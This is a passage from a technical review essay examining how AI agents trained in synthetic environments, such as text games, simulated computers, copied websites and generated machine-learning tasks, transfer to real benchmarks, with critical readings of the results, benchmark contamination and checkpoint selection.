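Step-by-step reasoning was one of two choices about the model that had larger effects. When Liu and colleagues turned it off, the mid-trained model still gained 51 points from RL in ALFWorld, but its WebShop success rate was 1.0%, compared with 30.5% with reasoning on. However, several Sokoban scores were higher without reasoning.

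Mid-training on an environment helped the model retain its performance there after RL on a different one. After RL on Sokoban, the mid-trained model lost 11% of its earlier WebShop success, compared with 56% for the other model. The recordings from WebShop and ALFWorld were the model's own attempts, including failures, so just being exposed to an environment seems to help.

Sokoban was not in the mid-training material, and the pattern reversed there. After RL in WebShop, Sokoban success fell from 14.1% to 9.0% with mid-training and rose from 12.5% to 12.8% without it. Liu and colleagues advise developers who don't know where a model will work to make the mid-training mixture as broad as possible. This is sensible, but the evidence of harm comes from one puzzle, with losses of 4 to 5 points.

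### Practice with an ordinary computer

Another approach is to train in an environment that many kinds of work share. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave models a simulated computer with a command line and a file editor. The training tasks were questions about material such as encyclopedia articles, fiction and news. This material was stored in files, often among irrelevant ones, so the model had to search for what it needed.

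Before training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did worse at mathematics with the computer than without it. After training, its mathematics score with the computer rose from 32.5 to 53.3, and its chemistry score rose from 49.3 to 63.3. It also stopped exploring aimlessly, and its average number of turns per task fell from 24 to 7. The subjects were new but the environment was the same, which is an easier shift than moving from BabyAI to WebShop. However, the model's mathematics score also rose without a computer, from 46 to 51.

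Software work improved much less. On SWE-bench Verified, the small model's score rose from 11.2% to 12.8%, and a 30-billion-parameter coding model's rose from 45.0% to 48.0%. Cheng and colleagues also trained both models on the same questions as plain text, with no computer, which gave scores of 12.8% and 47.6%. Compared with text-only training, practice with the computer therefore added nothing for the small model and 0.4 points for the large one, or two tasks on a benchmark of 500.

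The small model improved more on SWE-bench Verified with other training material, reaching 15.2% after practice on mathematics problems in the simulated computer and 17.4% after practice on software tasks. But the software tasks raised its mathematics score by only 4 points and lowered its physics score from 25.6 to 21.2. General practice with a computer seems to complement software training without replacing it.

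### Imitation and reinforcement

All of these experiments used RL, which had a reputation for generalising better than SFT. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* traces the claim "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" to Chu and colleagues, who tested it on synthetic tasks in 2025. Huan and colleagues reported a similar pattern that year for models trained on mathematics.

Later work suggests that these comparisons were often unfair to SFT. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, attribute SFT's poor generalization to training sets in which every instruction follows the same template. A model that has seen only one set of rules keeps applying them when the instructions change. When the training examples included varied instructions and worked reasoning, SFT matched or beat RL on their tests.

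Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, suggest that RL may carry over better than SFT because it uses more data. In their experiment, the model generated eight attempts at each mathematics problem during RL, whereas the usual SFT comparison uses one correct solution per problem. RL on mathematics raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on 12 tests of other reasoning from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one solution per problem improved the model's mathematics about as much as RL did, but led to lower scores on the other tests.

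Hou and colleagues then increased the SFT data. With about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as RL had used, SFT came close to RL. With about 98,000 incorrect ones added, SFT matched RL, perhaps because a solution with a wrong answer can still contain useful steps. The larger collections also included more of the rare solution methods, which the model used more often on the other tests.

The best mixture beat RL, but 90% of it came from a model already trained with RL. SFT could therefore pass on what that model had learned through RL, but this still depended on running RL first. Answer format may also explain part of the original gap. After SFT on another model's solutions, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the model was probably not giving its answers in the form the grader expected.

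These comparisons used single questions, so they don't settle which method suits agents that act over many turns, where one mistake can lead to more.

### More environments

A model trained in one environment may learn habits that work only there. Training in many environments should then help, as extra levels helped Cobbe and colleagues' game-playing agents. *RLVE* (2025) applies this idea to language models, using environments that are programs, each able to generate unlimited problems. The researchers trained four models on smaller and larger collections of these environments and tested them in 50 environments kept out of training. All four models did better after training on larger collections. *RLVE* argues that more problems from the same environments would not have been enough.

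*Agent-World* (2026) went much further, with a pipeline that collected data from the web, wrote software tools for using it, and generated tasks that a program or another model could grade. As the number of training environments rose from zero to 1,978, a model's average score across four areas of existing benchmarks rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. The largest gains came before 500 environments, with smaller gains after that.

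Results varied widely across tasks. Half of the 20-point average gain comes from web search, where the score rose from 7% to 47%, while the final 8B model still solved only about 4% of tasks involving GitHub or the note-taking application Notion. The score at zero environments equals that of the original Qwen3-8B, so the first part of the curve also includes the benefit of having any agent training at all. If the number of tasks grew with the number of environments, extra practice may explain some of the later gain.

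*EnvFactory* (2026) reports a similar curve on a smaller scale. For models of three sizes, scores on unfamiliar tools rose as the collection grew from 50 to 75, then 85 environments. The paper describes diminishing returns because the first increase brought a larger gain than the second. But the first added 25 environments and the second only 10, so one would expect a smaller gain even without diminishing returns.

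Variety can also make up for a lack of real material. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with training on 20,000 synthetic problems spread over four environments. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model did better at unfamiliar mathematics after the synthetic training. The synthetic set was also more varied, so this result doesn't show that synthetic problems are better than real ones.

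Training in many environments doesn't guarantee improvement on every test. *EnvScaler* (2026) trained models in many generated environments and found large average gains on two tests of tool use and a smaller one on a third. On the third test, further RL slightly lowered the score of its smallest model (1.7 billion parameters). *Agent-World* tested EnvScaler's 8-billion-parameter model on software repair and found that it scored lower than the Qwen model it was built from.

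Developers can choose training environments where the model is weak instead of adding environments indiscriminately. *Agent-World* tested its 14-billion-parameter model, had an agent diagnose the failures, and generated new training tasks to address them. Success on database tasks in a separate benchmark rose from 29.5% to 36.3% after one round and to 38.1% after a second. A company could do the same with failures from its own work if it could grade the new tasks.

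### From short tasks to long ones

Long tasks are expensive to build and run, so it would help if training on short ones were enough. *h1* (2025) tests this by chaining existing short problems into longer sequences, lengthening the chains as training proceeds, and scoring only the final outcome. The trained models improved on longer chains, on harder mathematics tests that were not built from chains, and on tests with long texts.

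Lengthening chains gradually matters because the chance of completing a chain shrinks with each added problem. Suppose a model solves each problem 80% of the time. It completes a chain of 10 about 11% of the time and a chain of 20 about 1% of the time. In eight attempts, it has a 60% chance of completing the shorter chain at least once, but only a 9% chance for the longer one. Training on short chains first raises the model's accuracy on each problem until it completes longer chains often enough to learn from them.

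A chain of problems is still much simpler than a long piece of work, because its builder has already decided the steps and their order. The engineer investigating the wrong invoice dates has to work these out, and may spend a day on a mistaken theory. Longer chains give practice in staying accurate and using earlier results, but not in deciding when to abandon a plan.

### Small models, simple worlds and few runs

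The models in these experiments mostly had between 1.7 and 30 billion parameters, and it isn't clear whether larger ones would transfer better. Larger networks generalised better in Cobbe and colleagues' experiments with games. A more capable model might need less practice to work out an unfamiliar interface, but it would also have more existing skill to lose.

The environments are simple too. WebShop has two commands, search and click, and TextCraft has three. Xi and colleagues limited the model's response to 8,192 tokens, about a tenth the length of the coding sessions in *TrajLong*. The request never changes during a task, and nobody clarifies it. Some of what the models learned may be specific to environments like these. Their reliance on BabyAI's list of actions seems to have been an example.

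Most of these teams also ran too few repetitions to measure small differences between environments reliably. Xi and colleagues give results for one trained model per setting. They average eight attempts per task, which reduces the noise in testing but doesn't measure how much results would vary between training runs. TextCraft has only 100 test tasks, so a score near 35% has a standard error of between 1.7 and 4.8 points, depending on how often repeated attempts at a task agree. The 2.5-point gain in TextCraft falls within that range, while the same model's 65-point gain in ALFWorld is far above it.

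## Experiments on software and computer tasks: from synthetic training to real repositories and websites

Other experiments test models on real repositories, live websites, and emulated phones and desktops. Most of the training tasks are still synthetic and the scores still come from automatic graders, but a gain on these tests matters more to users than a gain in a text game. These experiments are less controlled. Researchers usually run them to build a good model or show the value of a new collection of tasks, so they often change several things at once, and they choose which comparisons to publish.

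### From fixing bugs to writing tests

SWE-Gym was the first collection to package real GitHub issues for training agents, with the software installed and the tests ready to run. Zhu and colleagues compared it with three others: R2E-Gym, which builds tasks from commits; SWE-smith, which injects bugs; and their own SWE-Playground, which invents projects. Each model they compared was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B trained on recorded sessions.

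SWE-bench Verified tests the kind of repair that models practice in SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith. In SWT-Bench, the model receives a bug report and has to write a test that reproduces the bug rather than repair the code. The last column shows how much of the relevant code those tests run.

| Source of the training sessions | Sessions | Bugs fixed, SWE-bench Verified (%) | Bugs reproduced, SWT-Bench (%) | Coverage, SWT-Bench |
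|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.8 | 0.7 | 7.6 |
| SWE-Gym | 491 | 10.6 | 1.5 | 5.2 |
| R2E-Gym | 3,300 | 19.0 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| SWE-smith | 2,000 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 12.3 |
| SWE-Playground | 704 | 17.0 | 4.5 | 24.2 |

Training these models to fix bugs barely helped them write tests that reproduce bugs. The R2E-Gym model gained 17 points on SWE-bench Verified but none on SWT-Bench, where its tests exercised less code than the original model's. The SWE-smith model's tests exercised more code but reproduced no bugs.

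The SWE-Playground model did better at writing tests, but 183 of its 704 training sessions were spent on writing tests. Its result is therefore evidence that practice on invented projects carries over to real repositories, but does not show that fixing bugs teaches a model to write tests. Zhu and colleagues report that their model also did best on Commit-0, a benchmark of rebuilding whole libraries, but the same caveat applies because its training included 28 sessions of that kind of work. Training another model only on the bug-fixing sessions from the same projects would show whether practice at fixing bugs improves these other skills.

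On SWE-bench Verified, the three strongest models are within 19 tasks of each other out of 500. Each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so their order could easily change. Still, Zhu and colleagues' sessions from 28 invented projects gave about as large a gain as several times as many sessions from real repositories. Their sessions contained more tokens and tool calls on average, though, so the difference in the amount of practice is smaller than the session counts suggest. SWE-bench Verified and SWT-Bench both use Python, so neither tests whether these gains carry over to other programming languages.

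Gains are harder to achieve when a model is already good at the work. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained a model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token. Training had eight stages, starting with SFT followed by RL on reasoning, programming, instruction following and three kinds of agent work. The stage for coding agents used about 4,000 tasks from generated command-line exercises, environments based on sources such as Stack Overflow, and GitHub pull requests. This stage raised SWE-bench Verified from 65.6% to 67.8% and Terminal-Bench from 38.8% to 40.2%.

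Before this stage, the model already scored 15 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than the base model developer's own release, which scored 50.6%. Imitation probably explains much of that lead. The SFT mixture contained about 549,000 coding-agent examples, which made up a fifth of the text the model learned to produce. Chang and colleagues did not publish a SWE-bench score from immediately after SFT, so we don't know how much the RL stages between SFT and this one contributed.

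By the end of training, the 2.2-point gain had disappeared and the score was back to 65.6%, although Terminal-Bench had risen further, to 42.7%. Chang and colleagues ran the coding stage only for as long as they had computing power, and say it shows that the method works but not how much it could achieve. They didn't run either benchmark between the two later stages, so they can't tell which stage erased the gain.

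### Practice on copies of websites

Training agents on live websites is difficult because tasks go out of date, some sites block automated visitors, and a half-trained agent can't safely log in or buy anything. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on copies of websites would carry over to the real ones. The Microsoft team used a coding agent to help build working copies of four sites, each with its own database and realistic content. GPT-5.4 carried out tasks on the copies, and the team trained a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters on the successful sessions.

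They compared this model with one that had learned to use the harness by training only on a small number of sessions from unrelated sites. Both models then attempted tasks on the live sites from WebVoyager, a benchmark in which a language model grades the attempts.

| Live site | Unrelated sites only (%) | With practice on the copies (%) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 87.5 | 92.5 | 5.0 |
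| Apple | 68.8 | 81.3 | 12.5 |
| Hugging Face | 59.5 | 73.0 | 13.5 |
| GitHub | 75.6 | 85.4 | 9.8 |
| All four | 73.4 | 83.4 | 10.0 |

Training on the copies cut failures on the live sites by more than a third, even though the live sites had advertisements, delays and layouts that the copies lacked. Judging by the percentages, each site probably had about 40 tasks, so the gain on Allrecipes may be only two tasks, but all four scores rose.

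The test was close to the training because the agent had practised on copies of the test sites. This is realistic for a company that wants an agent to operate its own accounting system, since the company knows in advance which system to copy. But the result doesn't show that the same practice would help on a fifth site. The model that practised on the copies also had more training than the model it was compared with. A fairer comparison would train the other model on an equal number of sessions from copies of four other sites, which would show how much of the gain comes from knowing these particular sites.

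Awadallah and colleagues also tested transfer in the opposite direction, from the open web to synthetic applications. Their earlier model, Fara-7B, had trained only on the open web, and it completed 18.8% of tasks in six synthetic applications such as email and a calendar. Fara1.5-9B, which had practised in those applications, completed 71.8%. They take the low score as confirmation that skills learned on the open web are hard to transfer to applications behind a login. But many of the synthetic tasks require an irreversible step, like sending an email, and they had trained Fara-7B never to take one. It may have failed those tasks for that reason, which they don't discuss at that point. The two models also differ in size, starting model and training data.

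### Repairing synthetic websites before training

The Microsoft team typically put its synthetic sites through three to five rounds of human review. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, studied what happens without any checking. They had a language model generate 500 websites in six fields, including banking, healthcare and online shopping. Only 48.6% of the tasks were possible to complete on the sites as generated. Some links led nowhere, prices changed from page to page, and some forms had no submit button. Automated checks and repairs raised that share to 94.8%.

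The agent was a network with fewer than 10 million parameters, not a large language model, and it picked its next action from a list of those available on the current page. They trained it with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO, and then tested it on three existing benchmarks without further training.

| Training websites and reward | WebArena subset (%) | WebShop (%) | MiniWoB++ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
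| Unrepaired | 12.4 | 29.6 | 38.9 |
| Repaired, reward only for finishing | 14.7 | 37.2 | 48.5 |
| Repaired, reward for progress as well | 18.6 | 43.8 | 55.4 |

The full method beat training on unrepaired websites by 6.2, 14.2 and 16.5 points, but not all of this gain comes from the repairs. If the agent on the unrepaired sites was also rewarded only for finishing, the repairs account for 2.3 of the 6.2 points on WebArena, and the rewards for progress account for the other 3.9. Each WebArena score has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the benefit of repair alone is uncertain there, though it is clearer on the other two benchmarks.

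Zhang and colleagues suggest that the absolute gains were larger on WebShop and MiniWoB++ because those benchmarks are more like the training websites. That is plausible, but the results can be explained without it. Relative to its earlier level, the success rate rose by 50% on WebArena, 48% on WebShop and 42% on MiniWoB++, so the proportional gain was slightly larger on WebArena, the benchmark least like the training websites.

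Another of their experiments measured how much each kind of defect harms training, a question the audits of coding tasks mostly left open. They put defects back into repaired websites one type at a time and trained a new agent on each version. Wrong or placeholder content was the most common fault in the generated sites but often did little harm. Rarer faults that made a task impossible, such as a missing submit button, did the most harm. An agent that fills in a form correctly but can't submit it learns that its correct steps don't lead to success.

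This might be less of a problem for a large language model trained with GRPO, because a task on which every attempt scores zero produces no update. But if the grader gives credit for partial progress, some failed attempts score higher than others, and the task does produce an update.

### When synthetic practice stops helping

Whether synthetic practice helps also depends on what the model has already seen. In *MintAct*, Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026) at Apple trained a model to operate phones, desktops and websites from screenshots. They ran the same RL in synthetic phone and desktop environments on two starting models. One was the original Qwen3-VL-8B, and the other had already gone through SFT, partly on sessions recorded in AndroidWorld, which emulates an Android phone, and OSWorld, which runs a desktop computer in a container. Those two environments also supply two of the tests below.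 Neither model had trained on real data from iOSWorld, a benchmark for iPhone software.

| Model | Synthetic phone | Synthetic desktop | AndroidWorld | OSWorld-Verified | iOSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.9 | 39.3 | 47.6 | 33.9 | 2.3 |
| Original, after synthetic RL | 45.6 | 67.9 | 60.3 | 38.6 | 18.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 43.1 | 50.0 | 63.8 | 42.6 | 12.8 |
| Fine-tuned, after synthetic RL | 51.9 | 66.4 | 59.8 | 39.4 | 22.3 |

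Synthetic practice improved the original model's score on every benchmark. It added 12.7 points on AndroidWorld and 4.7 on OSWorld-Verified, although training used neither environment. It also raised the score on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on live websites, from 26.5 to 30.2.

The fine-tuned model improved in the synthetic environments but got worse in familiar ones, dropping 4.0 points on AndroidWorld and 3.2 on OSWorld-Verified. Gao and colleagues write that synthetic environments "lose their advantage" when real data is available, but this understates the result, since both scores fell. A developer who tracked only the synthetic scores would have missed the decline. RL directly in AndroidWorld and OSWorld raised the same model's scores to 66.7 and 48.3, respectively.

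On iOSWorld, however, synthetic practice helped both models. The pattern fits what Liu and colleagues found in their small environments, where a model that had already learned one environment could get worse at it after training on others. This suggests using synthetic environments for software that developers can't record or run at scale, then checking that the model hasn't got worse at using other software.

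Gao and colleagues also tested whether training on one type of device transfers to another. Starting from the fine-tuned model, they ran RL on phones, desktops, or both.

| RL environments | AndroidWorld | OSWorld-Verified | Online-Mind2Web | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 42.6 | 30.0 | 19.8 |
| Phones | 67.8 | 44.2 | 28.4 | 24.7 |
| Desktops | 64.7 | 49.2 | 27.7 | 23.3 |
| Both | 66.7 | 48.3 | 32.8 | 19.8 |

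The last column is the score on MM-ToolSandBox, in which the model receives images during a conversation and calls functions instead of clicking. Based on the joint-training scores, Gao and colleagues suggested that skills transfer more easily to similar work, such as using websites, than to less similar work, such as calling functions. But in the middle two rows, the tool-use score rose by 4.9 and 3.5 points while the live-website score fell. When they later ran joint RL on models that had been through a further round of fine-tuning, the tool-use score also rose at all three model sizes, from 21.3 to 24.5 in the largest. These results suggest that RL on phones and desktops often helps a little on other kinds of tasks, but that one training run isn't enough to show which ones.

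The later runs also give some evidence on model size, which the experiments in small worlds did not. Joint RL on phones and desktops raised the score on live websites by 5.6 points for the 2-billion-parameter model, 3.2 for the 4-billion model and 2.8 for the 8-billion model. Earlier training stages had included web tasks for all three. The smallest model gained the most, but it also started lowest, at 19.7 compared with 36.3 for the largest.

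### Tool use in a larger model

Before training their model on software, Chang and colleagues trained it to use tools in general. They started from AgentWorldModel, a public collection of 10,000 tasks in 1,000 synthetic environments. Each environment is a made-up service with a database and about 35 functions that read or change it. The model calls these functions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to software. In a music service, for example, the model might have to create a playlist of an artist's most popular tracks. A program then checks the database to determine whether the attempt succeeded.

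Most of the tasks were unsuitable. Some might have been impossible, since neither the model nor a stronger one ever solved them. The model solved others either every time or never. About 2,000 tasks remained, and the next table compares scores before and after RL on them.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Using tools through MCP | 35.0 | 42.8 | +7.8 |
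| Tau2-Retail | Serving a simulated shop customer | 74.0 | 83.8 | +9.8 |
| GPQA | Answering science questions | 73.4 | 76.4 | +3.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | Solving programming-contest problems | 71.2 | 73.4 | +2.2 |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 94.7 | 96.2 | +1.4 |
| AIME 2026 | Solving competition mathematics | 87.1 | 87.6 | +0.5 |

The difference between training and test is larger here than between a copied website and the original. MCP-Atlas and Tau2-Retail use none of the synthetic services from this stage, although the model still has to choose a function, read the result and plan the next call, as it did in training. It may also have already seen Tau2's tools during SFT. The gains are larger than most that Xi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues measured for transfer between small environments. One likely reason is that habits that work in only one environment, such as relying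 on a list of valid actions, help less when a model trains on 1,000 environments. Chang and colleagues did not vary the number of environments, though, so their experiment can't confirm this.

It also lacks a control model that received the same amount of RL on something else. The other four benchmarks are a rough substitute for one. Scores on them rose by 0.5 to 3.0 points, so a small part of the improvement in tool use may be general, but most of it seems to come from practice with tools.

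### A change of harness

A model trained in one harness may learn habits specific to that harness as well as skills that the work itself requires. The Cursor team's comparison of harnesses doesn't measure this effect because it used models that were already trained. Measuring it would require scoring a model before and after training, in both the training harness and an unfamiliar one. If the score rose by 10 points in the first and 6 in the second, 4 points of the gain would be specific to the training harness.

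Chang and colleagues trained a search agent with a cheap internal search engine and a limit of 100 tool calls per question. The tests used a different search engine, page reader and grader, and allowed 200 calls. The agent still improved by 3.0 points on BrowseComp, 5.4 on Seal-0 and 3.4 on HLE-Verified, all benchmarks of difficult questions. It therefore learned more than how to exploit one search engine. But the scores from before and after training both come from the test set-up, so they can't show how much of the gain failed to carry over from the training set-up.

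Failed attempts give another clue to how much a model learns about its harness. Before training, the Qwen model that Zhu and colleagues used submitted no code change in 45.8% of its attempts on SWE-bench Verified. After training on SWE-Playground, this fell to 6.4%. The untrained model fixed the bug in 1.8% of all attempts, or 3.3% of those in which it submitted a patch. If it had only learned to submit patches more often, and they were no better than before, it would have fixed the bug in 3.3% of the 93.6% of attempts with a patch, for a score of 3.1%. It actually scored 17.0%, so learning to submit patches explains only about 1.3 of the 15.2 points gained. The patches may still have improved partly because the model learned to use the file viewer and command line properly.

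Training in the wrong format can make a model much worse at full tasks. Gao and colleagues trained their model only on single steps, such as finding the right place to click on one screen. It became much better at this, and its score on UI-Vision, the hardest of these tests, rose from 25.3 to 59.3. But on tasks that take many steps, its score fell from 33.9 to 9.4 on OSWorld-Verified and from 26.5 to 2.0 on Online-Mind2Web. Its AndroidWorld score dropped by only 2 points, probably because the training included single steps from phone tasks. The model could no longer carry on after the first click, though it could presumably still recognise a button. SFT on whole sessions restored its ability to continue.

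How a harness prompts a model affects its scores even without any training. When Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-4 on their three web benchmarks, prompting it to reason before each action (a method called ReAct) raised its scores by 4.7 to 6.4 points. Their own small network still beat it, scoring 18.6% on the WebArena subset to GPT-4's 15.3%. They caution that this doesn't show the network is the better agent, since GPT-4 had to work from a text description of each page and a fixed list of actions, which were all the network had ever used.

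A test harness can also remove help that a model has learned to rely on. Awadallah and colleagues trained Fara-1.5 to stop and ask the user when information is missing or an action needs permission. Automatic tests have no user, so the harness answers every question with the same instruction to carry on without inventing details or taking an irreversible step. The researchers do not report how much this changes the scores. Such a test can't reward good questions, so it could underestimate a model that asks them.

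### When the benchmark resembles the training data

These gains are hard to interpret mainly because a public benchmark may resemble the training data or even be part of it. The clearest case is contamination, where the model has trained on the test questions themselves. This can happen even when the training tasks are synthetic. Chang and colleagues took about 20 eight-word phrases from each benchmark item, searched for them in nine million training examples, and removed any example that contained at least half of an item's phrases. Of the 3,529 examples removed, 3,321 overlapped with Terminal-Bench, and all of those came from a single synthetic collection of command-line tasks.

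Searching training data for phrases from a benchmark misses reworded questions. For mathematics and science, Chang and colleagues also searched for examples with a similar meaning and checked the closest matches by hand. This found 42 contaminated pairs of training examples and benchmark problems beyond the 26 found by an exhaustive phrase search, which had therefore missed 62% of the known cases. For benchmarks of software and tool use, including SWE-bench Verified, they relied on phrase searches. People outside the company that pre-trained a model usually can't screen its pre-training data, and OpenAI's audit found a model recalling details of published fixes.

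Comparing the same model before and after training removes some of this problem, because whatever it had memorised was available both times. But training can also help the model use what it memorised. Suppose a model remembers the fixes for 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified but can't operate the harness well enough to apply them. Practice on unrelated repositories might raise its score by up to 10 percentage points without making it better at finding an unfamiliar bug.

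A model can also learn a benchmark's rules from training data that doesn't repeat its questions. One of the 17 public collections in the SFT mixture for Rufus-Air, AReaL-tau2-data, is named after the customer-service benchmark Tau2. The phrase search found no overlap with the benchmark. Yet the finished model scored 93.0 on the telecoms part of Tau2, compared with 32.7 for the base model developer's release, and led by only 5 to 7 points on the retail and airline parts. Familiarity with Tau2's tools and procedures is one possible explanation, but it would not explain the 9.8-point gain in retail from the later RL stage, which started from a model already trained on the collection.

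MintAct's scores on AndroidWorld and OSWorld-Verified are similarly limited as evidence of transfer. Gao and colleagues generated about 3,000 RL tasks in each of these environments, so the model had already trained in the environments where it was tested, though on different tasks. Its score on OSWorld-Verified rose from 33.9 to 48.9 over the full course of training, which is a real improvement but shows little about how it would handle a company's own desktop software. Its rise from 26.5 to 39.1 on live websites is better evidence of how it handles unfamiliar environments, because the training sites were not built from the test.

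Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark by using its scores to make decisions. During RL on programming problems, Chang and colleagues tracked the score on LiveCodeBench, continued from the checkpoint where it peaked, at 75.9, and used that same score as the result for the stage. If ten checkpoints were equally good and each score had a random error of one point, the highest-scoring one would look about 1.5 points better than it was. That would be a small part of this stage's 7.3-point gain, but most of the 2.2 points that the coding-agent stage added on SWE-bench Verified.

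## Experiments on training models for research

Developers can generate research tasks much as they generate bugs and websites, if they decide in advance what counts as progress. In machine learning, that is usually a number, such as a classifier's accuracy, which a program calculates after each attempt. For research on the web, a model checks the answer or report against a list of requirements. In both kinds of task, the model being trained works on a question it was given.

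### Generating machine-learning problems

Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026), in *ML-AutoResearch*, had GPT-5 do nearly all the work of building tasks. It proposed 1,000 topics, such as detecting anomalies in tables, and for each one wrote a problem and named a dataset. The pipeline then looked for the dataset on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, and found nothing suitable for 86 topics. For the rest, GPT-5 looked at a few rows of the data, then wrote a baseline solution and a program to score attempts at improving it.

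The pipeline then tested each task by having GPT-5 attempt it once. If the attempt crashed or produced no valid score, GPT-5 either repaired the code using the error messages or rewrote it from scratch, since repairs alone tended to preserve a flawed design. After repeated tries, 359 tasks still failed, which left 555. This check shows only that a task runs, so a task about predicting house prices would pass even if the prices had leaked into the input data and any attempt could score perfectly.

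GPT-5 attempted each remaining task up to 256 times. It beat the baseline at least once on 360 tasks, produced valid solutions but never beat the baseline on 123, and produced nothing valid on 72. Some of those 72 may be broken rather than hard.

Cai and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train smaller Qwen models on about 17,000 of 34,000 recorded attempts. The best of the filters they compared kept only attempts that beat the baseline, which excluded every attempt at the 195 tasks that GPT-5 never improved on. They also dropped recordings of more than 32,768 tokens, about 35% of the total, because training on shortened versions gave worse results. The training data therefore consisted of fairly short successes and included little of what a researcher does when an idea fails for days.

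### Better results, or just more results

The main tests were MLGym, a set of 13 machine-learning problems, and MLAgentBench, a smaller set with different code and scoring programs. Both scores in the table combine several tasks and are averaged over three evaluations.

| Model | MLGym before | MLGym after | Relative gain | MLAgentBench before | MLAgentBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.911 | 0.963 | 5.7% | 0.000 | 0.101 |
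| Qwen3-8B | 0.892 | 0.973 | 9.1% | 0.044 | 0.215 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.929 | 0.984 | 5.9% | 0.126 | 0.420 |

The MLGym gains depend partly on chance during training. When Cai and colleagues trained the two larger models three times each, the average gain was 4.4% for the 8B model and 4.0% for the 14B model. The MLAgentBench gains look larger but are less certain, because there are few tasks and the scores varied widely between evaluations. Qwen2.5-3B also improved on MLGym. Cai and colleagues count it as a second model family, although the same developer makes both families.

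Much of the improvement came from the models producing valid solutions more often. The published results for the 13 MLGym tasks add up to 21 valid solutions in 39 runs for the 8B model before training and 38 afterward. For the 14B model, the total rose from 29 to 38. On the eight tasks where the 14B model had already succeeded in all three runs, training improved its average result on five, one of them only from 2.633 to 2.638, and worsened it on three. Before training, the models mostly failed by repeating ineffective edits until they ran out of turns. Afterward, the most common failure was submitting in the wrong format.

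That is still useful, since an agent that can't finish an experiment can't learn anything from it. But it is closer to learning how to run experiments than to learning which ones are worth running. Cai and colleagues similarly say that imitation teaches a model to carry out and refine experiments but does not directly train exploration or scientific novelty. They suggest RL on the same tasks as the next step.

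They also checked whether the benefit depended on imitating GPT-5. When they used attempts by the open model Qwen3-32B instead, only 2,100 recordings remained after filtering, and the MLGym gains were 3.0% for the 8B model and 3.2% for the 14B model. The 14B model improved in all three evaluations. The 8B model improved clearly in one, stayed level in another and got worse in the third, so its gain could be noise.

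### How different the test tasks are

MLGym differs little from the training environment, because Cai and colleagues built their training tasks in its format and ran them in its harness. They found no shared eight-word phrases between training and test descriptions on either benchmark. Only 6 of the 555 training tasks scored above 0.60 on a model-based measure of similarity in meaning, where identical texts score 1. These checks make copied tasks unlikely, but they would not reveal two differently worded tasks that use the same dataset.

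MLAgentBench and the third benchmark, AutoResearch, are better tests of transfer to a new environment. In AutoResearch, the agent adjusts the training script of a small language model so that the model predicts text more accurately. The trained agents got results about 5% better than the baselines' and usually found better settings on the first try.

All three benchmarks nevertheless give the agent working code, a number to improve and a fixed budget, as the training tasks do. None tests whether the agent can notice that it is improving the wrong number. In the terms used earlier, the experiment covers new tasks and environments but not a new kind of work.

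### Questions written backward from their answers

In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to find information on the web and write reports with citations. Their pipeline starts from popular Google search terms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 browses the web for material on those terms, derives facts that a good answer would have to contain, and arranges them in a "rubric tree". The leaves are requirements that a program or model can check one at a time, and each branch combines the scores below it. Claude writes the question only after building this tree, and GPT-5 writes the program that grades the answers.

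Working in this order avoids a fault that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, where the tests came from a fix and the instruction from an earlier complaint. Human reviewers checked 100 of the questions used for SFT and found only one that omitted a requirement in its tree. Reaching that rate took heavy filtering, which kept 5,934 of 17,000 generated questions with checkable answers and 2,227 of 3,000 requests for open-ended reports.

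Grading the reports took three attempts. When a model marked each requirement as unmet, partly met or met, about half of all reports scored close to 1. When it instead compared each report with a reference report and declared a winner, the agent lost nearly every time. Both methods leave too little difference between attempts for RL to learn from. The method that worked gives both reports marks for every requirement and computes

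score = J(agent's report) / (J(agent's report) + J(reference))

where J is the weighted total. If the agent's report gets 0.72 and the reference 0.80, the score is 0.47. The trainer converts scores into five reward levels, and 0.47 earns 0.5, so the agent gets credit for coming close.

The reward also depends on whether the cited pages support the claims. If s is the reward for meeting the rubric and f is the share of checked citations that support their claims, the total is 0.75s + 0.25sf. A complete answer with 80% of its citations supported scores 0.95, but an answer with s = 0 scores zero even if all its citations are supported. This is one of the few training rewards that penalize unsupported claims directly, though it relies on a model to judge what counts as support.

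To compare training recipes fairly, Xie and colleagues applied theirs to a 30-billion-parameter model, the same size as two other open research agents.

| Benchmark | What it tests | QUEST-30B | Tongyi DeepResearch | OpenResearcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Finding one obscure fact | 37.0 | 43.4 | 26.3 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | The same, in a fixed collection | 48.2 | 44.5 | 54.8 |
| HLE | Answering expert questions | 24.6 | 32.9 | 19.6 |
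| GAIA | Answering an assistant's questions | 69.0 | 70.9 | 64.1 |
| WideSearch | Collecting many facts | 54.2 | 37.3 | 19.2 |
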